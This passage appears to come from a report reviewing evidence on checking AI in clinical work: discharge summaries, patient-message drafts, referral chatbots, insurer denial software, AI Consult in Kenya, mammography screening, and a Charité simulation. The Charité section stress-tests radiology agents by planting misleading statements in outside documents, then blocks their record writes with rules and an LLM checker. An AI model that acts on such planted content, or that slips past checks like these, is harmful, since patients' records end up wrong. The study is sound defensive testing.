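Early evidence on unedited drafts favored doctors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), 22 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared narratives written by doctors and by GPT-4 for 100 short hospital stays. GPT-4's narratives were about as good overall, but they were less comprehensive and averaged 2.91 errors each, against 1.82 for the doctors'. The result, from an analysis done in July 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because later comparisons have reversed the finding on completeness.

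The largest of these is a 2026 study of 1,294 stays at Imperial's hospitals. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model already old by then, with a prompt clinicians had helped write. Twelve doctors who routinely write summaries judged an unedited AI draft for half the stays and the summary a doctor had written at the time for the other half, without knowing the source. According to Imperial College London, the reviewers would have signed 92% of the AI drafts with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the doctors' summaries.

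*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of AI drafts and 45.1% of doctors' summaries had a harm rating of 3 or higher for missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. This is strong evidence that the AI drafts were better than ordinary practice in those hospitals.

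The study is weaker evidence that doctors can sign the drafts quickly. The doctors refused to sign or wanted major changes to only about 8% of AI drafts, but more than a quarter had a harm score of at least 3. So at least 18% of the drafts must have had such a score even though the doctors would have signed them with minor changes or none. Adding a missing line about ibuprofen is a minor change to the text, but it could prevent a serious bleed. The study did not test whether a doctor on a shift would make that change.

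The patients stayed a median of three days, so their charts were probably short. Stony Brook University Hospital in New York tested AI drafts for longer stays, of 7 to 21 days, in a study published on November 2, 2026. Hospitalists and primary care physicians compared an AI draft with the human summary for each of 60 stays. HeadTopics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* reports that reviewers preferred the AI version in 95% of cases and found that it left out fewer details. Both kinds of summary contained errors, and the reviewers' ratings of how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be showed no statistically significant difference.

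The primary care physicians' views are especially useful because they receive these documents. They found the AI versions easier to understand, easier to explain to patients and more useful for arranging follow-up. The study design also made omissions easier to see than they are on a ward. A reviewer with two summaries of the same stay can notice that only one mentions a stopped drug, whereas a doctor signing a single draft can compare it only with the chart.

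To measure a detection rate, researchers have to count errors both before and after a doctor's review. Only the small trial in the children's emergency department did so:

| Study | What it tested | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Live use | Physicians' reports on 100 drafts | Not counted |
| Children's emergency department (Yesil) | Live use, with edited drafts | Counted | Counted |
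| NYU Langone (Small and colleagues) | Edited drafts in a simulation | Not counted | Rated by comparison |
| Korean emergency notes (JUCM) | Unedited and edited drafts from 50 cases | Quality scores | Quality scores |
| Imperial College London | Unedited drafts | Rated | No review step |
| Stony Brook | Unedited drafts | Rated | No review step |
| UCSF (Williams and colleagues) | Unedited drafts | Counted | No review step |

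The three hospitals that tested only unedited drafts all assume that a doctor will review them in practice. Their results are encouraging about the AI's drafting but don't measure how well doctors check it. Hospitals could measure that fairly easily by keeping each unedited draft and, for a random sample of patients, having someone compare the draft with the signed version and the chart. Software may eventually do part of that comparison.

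### The dispute over the NHS tool

In England, doctors and the NHS have argued over how much of this evidence a hospital needs before it starts using AI to draft discharge summaries. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began using such a tool in August 2025. An LLM takes details such as diagnoses and test results from the record and writes parts of the summary. The tool runs on the NHS's Federated Data Platform, and the NHS planned to offer it nationally. *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) describes it as part of a government program to speed up discharge and free hospital beds.

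The platform's Check and Challenge Group, which includes the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for family doctors, saw a demonstration in September 2025. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), members asked whether the tool counted as a medical device and warned that it might lose clinically relevant information. One member questioned whether using patients' data to validate a tool still in development counts as direct care, the usual basis for sharing records within the NHS. The group wanted more evidence of safety and formal regulation before further deployment. In December, HSJ (2025), a trade publication for health managers, called the matter a "spiralling regulatory row".

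The platform's team replied that talks with the regulator, the MHRA, were under way. It also said the tool was meant to support clinical judgment and had several validation steps to reduce the risk of losing information. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, had been assured that a human would sign off every summary as the final step, but it was still worried about the speed of the rollout.

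Human sign-off partly answers the objection, because it gives a doctor the chance to remove false statements and makes someone responsible for the document. It is much less effective against lost information, because omissions are the errors a signer is least likely to notice. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, who chairs the RCGP, asked for an independent evaluation in a range of settings, including busy ones, with the results published in full. Her standard was that AI drafting should be no less safe and effective than current practice. That is reasonable, because demanding error-free drafts would leave patients with doctors' summaries, which also contain plenty of errors. The Imperial study suggests that a good tool could meet this standard, but the study examined a different tool and did not cover live use.

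Jonathan Orritt, a deputy director at NHS England, presented the tool at a trade show on April 29, 2026. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that it was a Class I medical device at the time, with NHS England as its manufacturer, and was in use at two London trusts. The clinician responsible for the patient was to review each document in full.

The tool's status as a Class I device doesn't provide the independent evaluation the RCGP wanted, because devices in this lowest-risk class need no outside examination. NHS England is in an awkward position because it makes the tool, promotes it and issues guidance to the hospitals that use it. Each hospital must still do its own safety assessment, but may find it harder to refuse a product from NHS England than one from an ordinary supplier.

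The MHRA's July 2026 guidance on ambient scribes leaves software that only drafts summaries for a clinician's review outside medical device law. NHS England's tool therefore appears to carry monitoring and reporting duties that a commercial scribe with a similar function could avoid. The difference may lie in what each manufacturer says its product is for, which matters little to a family doctor reading the summary. The Royal College of Physicians argues that when an AI summary informs diagnosis or treatment, it is hard to claim the software isn't supporting decisions. A discharge summary nearly always informs treatment, since the next doctor uses it to decide which drugs to continue.

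## Checking AI work in care coordination

Care coordination consists of the messages, referrals, letters and insurance requests that connect one part of a patient's care to the next. A doctor who signs a discharge summary has usually met the patient, but many people who check coordination paperwork have not. A nurse may approve a message to someone she has never seen, and an employee at a family doctor's practice may file a letter about a hospital visit that nobody there witnessed.

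The specialist who receives Mrs Dunn's referral also can't tell whether the nurse read it closely or just clicked "send", and may assume that she checked it. If the nurse assumes that the specialist will check it, neither of them reviews it.

### Replies to patients' messages

More than 100 US health systems already use AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies.

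The team recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each physician handled 18 patient messages, all with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

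Each of the four errors in AI-drafted patient messages got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians who reviewed them, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one physician corrected all four.

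Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. In total, 13 to 15 left the error in each draft, so at least four edited the text without fixing the error.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians said they found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, which partly explains these ratings. But, as with Stanford's safety ratings, the physicians could not take account of errors they had missed.

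The clot and the ketoacidosis are the most worrying misses because the evidence was in the patient's own message. The physicians had to recognize from a short message that the patient needed urgent care, not search a long chart as they would for an omission in a discharge summary. A calm draft reply may have made that harder. It might help to have the clinician read the message and decide how urgent it is before the draft appears. This resembles committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's and would take only a few seconds, but Biro and colleagues did not test it.

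The study was small, and no group answered the messages without AI, so some physicians might have missed the clot anyway. They also had no real patients to worry about. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and errors may be rarer in practice, in which case the prevalence effect could lower detection further. Biro and colleagues suspect the many sound drafts had already made the physicians less watchful.

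Clinicians in live pilots seem more skeptical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. Time savings were inconsistent. Clinicians who are free to ignore a draft may discard the poor ones, which would limit the harm. But these pilots mostly measured how much clinicians edited, and Biro and colleagues' results show that an edited message can still contain the original error.

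A patient who receives a reassuring reply will probably assume that a doctor considered her symptoms. If Mrs Dunn writes that her stools have turned black, a possible sign of bleeding, and is told that her diet is the cause, she may stay at home.

### A chatbot that prepares the specialist

In China, many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist knows almost nothing about them beforehand. PreA, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, interviews patients before the visit and writes the missing referral report. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of PreA with 111 specialists in 24 fields at two teaching hospitals in western China.

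The trial's analysis included 2,069 participants, mostly patients, with some relatives or other carers. Of these, 691 used PreA alone, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant and 689 did not use it. An interview took about three and a half minutes. PreA then produced a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and treatment, and one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. For patients who had not used PreA, the specialist received only their age and sex.

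| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's time reading the report | about 15 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's rating of the report's help with coordination (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA, or about 24% shorter including the specialist's reading time. Participating specialists also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial (28.5 against 24.8), although this comparison was not randomized. The assistants' help made no significant difference, but they helped patients use the chatbot and did not check its reports, so this result is not evidence that checking the reports is unnecessary.

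The coordination ratings differed so much partly because the trial compared PreA with a weak alternative, a sheet with the patient's age and sex. Almost any report would help more than that, and the trial did not compare PreA with a family doctor's letter.

Fifteen seconds is too short to verify a report of this kind. But the specialist then met the patient and could ask about anything doubtful, which the physicians who reviewed AMIE's consultations could not do directly. The real check was therefore the consultation, which PreA shortened. The specialist may have saved time by not repeating questions the patient had already answered, or may have skipped other questions because the report seemed complete. The trial measured no health outcomes that could help distinguish these possibilities.

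### Whether the specialists copied the chatbot

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists had adopted PreA's conclusions without thinking for themselves. Using 876 clinical notes, they trained software to tell which ones came from patients who had used PreA. The software did little better than chance, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly between the two groups. The team calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

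That conclusion is too strong. The team had specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't copy text into their notes. A hospital that puts the report in its record system, where specialists can copy from it, might get a different result. The software also looked for systematic differences between the groups' notes, so it could easily miss a few specialists who accepted a wrong diagnosis and described it in their own words.

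PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. This result is also hard to interpret, because high agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that specialists followed it. The team planted no errors and had no independent diagnosis for each patient, so the trial can't measure how often specialists caught PreA's mistakes.

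### Splitting the check on a referral

The Mayo Clinic divides the review of some referrals between two teams. Its software flags hospital patients who may benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. A member of the palliative care team monitors the flags and adjusts for staffing and the number of patients. The software also prepares a referral order, but the patient's own physician decides whether to place it.

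In a randomized trial, timely palliative care referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%, according to Becker's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion*. These impressive results are for the whole program, so they do not show how much the human checks contributed. Splitting the checks between the palliative care team and the ward physician is sensible because the team can judge which needs it can meet and the physician knows the patient. Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care at Mayo, said that ward clinicians were skeptical of recommendations when his team had not first built a relationship with them.

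Neither reviewer's approval ensures that a referral arrives, so someone has to check a week or two later that the appointment was booked. An agent could do this, but if it also writes the follow-up record, a person should occasionally compare its entries with the clinic's bookings.

### A false diagnosis in a London record

When a hospital writes to a family doctor in England, someone at the practice has to pick out the important facts and file them. Annie, a tool from Anima Health, suggests a summary and a set of codes, which are standard labels that let other computer systems recognize a diagnosis. A person at the practice is supposed to review each document before filing it.

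Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes the case of a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The AI summary that entered his record around that time did not mention tonsillitis. It falsely recorded type 2 diabetes and chest pain, probably from coronary artery disease, and listed doses of drugs he was not taking. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

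According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service, the employee who reviewed the summary noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The man later received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, presumably because of the false entry. At an unrelated blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them looked through his notes and found the AI summary.

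The reviewer caught the error, so telling staff to read more carefully would not have prevented the failure. It happened at release, when the wrong version could still be saved. Software could reduce this risk by requiring the reviewer to reject a bad summary, and so delete it, before writing a new one.

Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and said that Anima only makes suggestions to a human reviewer. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee has the better argument, because people who process documents all day will sometimes save the wrong version, and this does little harm when the draft is nearly right. Still, we can't estimate from a single case how often this happens.

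Once the false diagnosis was in the record, there was no further planned check. The nurse discovered it only because the patient was in front of her and could say that he didn't have diabetes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has found that patients are often the ones who notice these errors. Patients are less likely to notice a missing instruction than a disease they have never had, and the NHS employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice an error at all.

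### Predicting who will need a nursing facility

Some patients are well enough to leave the hospital but not to go home. In the United States they often go to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. Finding a place can take days, so hospitals want to know early who will need one.

NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes a two-step tool, published in npj Health Systems in 2026, that predicts whether a patient will go to a nursing facility. An LLM first extracts seven risk factors, such as the patient's living situation and ability to manage daily tasks, from the doctor's admission note. A second model then makes the prediction from this "risk snapshot", which is 94% shorter than the note. The team trained its models on 3,000 patients and tested them on 1,000 others. The best model was right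 88% of the time.

That figure is less informative than it seems. About 15% of the hospital's inpatients go to a nursing facility. If the test group had the same mix, a tool that predicted "home" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time. A hospital would need to know what share of the patients who went to a facility were identified by the tool, and how many of its alarms were false.

Nurse case managers, who arrange care after discharge, also read the snapshots and made their own predictions without seeing the model's. When the model gave a high-risk score, a nurse was 13.5 times more likely to flag the patient. Hiding the model's prediction was good practice because it kept the nurses from anchoring on it. But the nurses and the model used the same snapshots. If the LLM had left out that a patient lived alone, neither prediction would have accounted for it, and their agreement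 would have been falsely reassuring.

The care team sees the snapshot as well as the score. William Small, who led the study, says this helps them decide whether to trust the prediction. They can make the check more independent by opening the admission note or asking a physical therapist who has watched the patient walk. The prediction expires after five days so that nobody plans from outdated information. NYU Langone Health has since added the tool to its record system as an option for internal medicine patients. Small hopes to run a randomized trial in which care teams see the prediction for some patients but not others.

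Mistakes at this stage are fairly easy to correct. If the tool wrongly predicts that Mrs Dunn will need a facility, a case manager may make a few unnecessary phone calls. If it wrongly predicts she will go home, the search for a facility may start late, but therapists and her family can still object. The larger risk is that the team treats the prediction as a judgment of what she needs. The models learned from where patients went, and some patients may have gone home only because no facility or insurer would accept them.

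### Who may refuse to pay

Insurers make similar predictions, but they can use them to decide how much care to cover. Medicare Advantage is private insurance that provides Medicare benefits. In 2026, 95% of its members are in plans that require approval before a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

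Medicare's regulations require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a case before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary. In 2024, Medicare told plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets a similar rule for state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI involved must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups of patients.

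Both rules require a clinician for a denial but not for an approval. This makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without care, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. However, neither rule sets a minimum review time or requires the clinician to form an opinion before seeing the software's prediction.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, says its process works as the rules intend. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. When a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information individually and decides. The company calls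 its prediction software, nH Predict, a "care support tool".

### What happens when patients appeal

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that 19 Medicare Advantage organizations denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the organizations reversed 95% of the appealed denials. If physicians had reviewed every denial carefully, few of those appeals should have succeeded.

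For every 1,000 requests, there were about 120 denials, 22 appeals and 21 reversals. The other 98 or so denials stood because nobody appealed them. The 95% reversal rate can't be applied to those denials, since people probably appeal their strongest cases. But even if all 98 were correct, the organizations reversed about 17% of their denials, which is a poor result for decisions that a clinician was supposed to check.

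NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when organizations reviewed requests themselves and 9% when they used other contractors. Plans reversed 97% of its appealed denials. The figures do not show how many of these cases involved nH Predict, so they are better evidence about the clinicians' review than about the software.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objects that the inspector gave no reasons for the denials. Its spokesman, Chris Bond, says plans often reverse a denial because the provider sends information that was missing from the first request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). Plans may also deny a request for administrative reasons, such as a facility being outside the plan's network.

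The objection is reasonable, and the inspector's summary can't rule it out. But the objection also suggests that many reviewers decide without the information they need. A phone call to the hospital before the denial could have the same effect as an appeal, without making a frail patient or a worried family file one. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, wants plans to explain each reversal, which would separate denials caused by missing paperwork from those caused by bad judgment.

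### The lawsuits over algorithmic denials

Patients' families have been suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict since November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that the software estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

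The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint. That number is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how often the software is wrong.

More seriously, the newsletter alleges that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who were supposed to exercise judgment risked discipline if they missed it. If that is right, employees had a strong reason to agree with the software whatever they saw in the patient's record. Van de Sande and colleagues include authority to challenge an output among their conditions for meaningful oversight, and reviewers who fear punishment for challenging one have little such authority.

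UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has not ruled on this. In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the families argue that the company broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case is therefore partly about whether a promised human check took place.

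The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment, and who sits on its internal AI Review Board. The company must also hand over performance and pay records for the coordinators and physicians who recommend care after a hospital stay, but not the source code or underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company changed its contractor and its software together, the timing suggests but does not establish that the software caused the increase.

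The families want to represent everyone UnitedHealth denied benefits because of nH Predict. In May 2026 the court postponed the deadlines for that request in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and by October it had not approved a class. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

A case against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx, which the plaintiffs say let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked a California federal court on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million members. Cigna has said publicly that PxDx checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. Patients may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor who spends one second on a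 claim can't have read the patient's record.

UnitedHealth's records could provide a better test than either side's description of the process. If physicians judge each case for themselves, they should often end coverage earlier or later than nH Predict forecast. If coverage almost always ended on the forecast date, that would suggest the physicians deferred to the software, unless its forecasts were extremely accurate. The most informative cases would be those where the patient's notes gave a clear reason for a longer stay than the software predicted.

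## Software as the checker

UnitedHealth's physicians are supposed to check what software predicts. Hospitals can also have software check a clinician or another program. Software can search a long chart quickly and doesn't tire. But it can use only what someone has recorded, and its warning prevents an error only if the maker acts on it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training but no medical degree. An LLM tool called AI Consult reviews the officers' work during each visit.

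In an early version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025. It runs whenever an officer finishes typing in a key part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. The software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns one of three signals, on average in under three seconds:

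- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the officer can choose to read.
- Red means a possible safety problem. A message pops up, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

A red alert from AI Consult led one officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Officers make every decision and can leave the plan unchanged after a red alert. AI Consult is therefore weaker than a banking checker, because it can interrupt the maker but can't block the plan. It also comments only on what officers have already written, so they form their own view first.

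Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda changed the timing. It also loosened the threshold for gaps in the patient's history, because early versions raised too many red alerts about them. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

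Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Errors remained common in both groups. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

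The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to respond to it. For comparison, the software also ran for the clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. In the first month, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed coaches at each clinic and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The unresolved share fell to about 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

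Two deaths during the study show that software can detect a problem without preventing harm. In one case, the software flagged that a young adult with chest pain needed a closer examination, but the clinician was in the group without access to the alerts. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, was in the group whose clinicians could see alerts and died early in the rollout. The software had recommended oxygen in a red alert, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw it.

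Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red one. The colors were informative, but a clinician who treated green as approval would have missed many errors.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and the physician raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The study is still good evidence that the notes improved, because assignment was random and the ratings were blinded.

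### Why outcomes did not clearly improve

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous test of outcomes. In this cluster-randomized trial, the team randomly assigned clinicians, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool. The trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or a missed diagnosis.

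Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (plausible range 13 fewer to one more), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Yet the quality of the notes improved again. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. For both, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

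These results are compatible partly because most errors do not cause treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. A cold wrongly treated with an antibiotic goes away anyway, and untreated high blood pressure may do no visible harm for years.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of these failures, a group similar to the comparison group would have about 82 failures with the tool instead of 94. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a 13% reduction would take roughly 90,000 patients, even before accounting for each officer treating many of them.

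Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They considered about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

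A less favorable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The physicians who rated visits saw only the record, and AI Consult encourages officers to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. In the later trial, officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever or to refer malnourished children, though these comparisons involved few patients.

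Outcome measures can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). A patient who wants an antibiotic may be satisfied if they get one, so a better decision could lead to an extra visit and look like a worse result.

The studies suggest that AI Consult improves decisions somewhat, but that its effect on short-term outcomes was too small for this trial to detect. They don't establish that patients benefit. Both studies used GPT-4o, so a newer model might give better advice, but it would help only if officers followed it.

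### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Breast screening provides stronger evidence for software as a checker. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

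Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The software therefore advised the first reader and partly replaced the second. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that the system misses fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

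Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for about 106,000 women:

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

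The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse. The team had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in headlines could be due to chance.

The share of cancers found rose significantly. Most of the increase came from detecting more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms. But the improvement held for invasive cancers, which can spread, so it did not come only from finding the earliest abnormalities.

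The radiologists in MASAI could see the software's marks and may sometimes have followed wrong ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did not see the AI's results. In that trial, one radiologist and the AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, if not more.

These results are good reasons to let software replace some second readings of mammograms, but they are weaker evidence for using an LLM to check discharge summaries. A mammogram reader has one main question to answer, the image contains most of the evidence, and many missed cancers are eventually diagnosed. A discharge summary contains dozens of claims, and if a line about ibuprofen is missing, nobody may ever connect a later bleed to the omission.

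### Checking an agent before it writes to the record

When the maker is an agent, software can inspect each action just before it takes effect. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test of this arrangement at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, in October 2026.

The team invented 48 cases covering three office tasks in radiology. The agent had to record whether anyone had communicated a finding, prepare notes for a meeting about cancer treatment, or update the status of a recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, the team made a second version with one misleading statement in an outside document, written to look like an ordinary clinical mistake. For example, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

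Six agents attempted all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese companies. The levels were cumulative:

1. **Permissions only.** The system confirmed basic matters such as whether the agent had access and whether an action concerned the right patient.
2. **Fixed rules.** Eleven rules also checked, for example, whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the same examination, and whether the record contained an event that the agent claimed had happened.
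3. **Rules and an LLM checker.** An LLM then compared each action that passed the rules with the available documents. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong dates, contradictions and, at the end of the task, relevant omissions.

If a safeguard blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice. A separate program without an LLM scored the results against answers that three radiologists had agreed on. High-severity errors were those that could have immediate consequences for the patient, such as naming the wrong side or falsely ruling out a finding.

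| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error | With a misleading document | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 25.0% | 14.9% |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 21.6% | 11.5% |
| Rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 17.4% | 8.3% |

Together, the safeguards reduced the number of episodes with high-severity errors by about a third. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the further drop from the LLM checker was statistically significant. The choice of agent made a bigger difference. With permissions only, the high-severity error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet an advantage.

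The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that included one, whether or not they went on to make a high-severity error. More than half of the written statements with high-severity errors in these cases cited it as their source. A rule that requires a source can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent has a source but relies on the wrong one.

The cases were all synthetic, and the averages across agents came from an exploratory analysis, so the error rates don't predict what would happen in a hospital. The comparison between safeguards is still informative because every agent was tested on the same cases with and without them.

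### A clot that nobody had reported

In one case, a patient had a planned CT scan to follow up a bulge in the aorta. The scan unexpectedly showed a large clot in the lung with signs of strain on the heart. There was no record that anyone had told the referring doctor.

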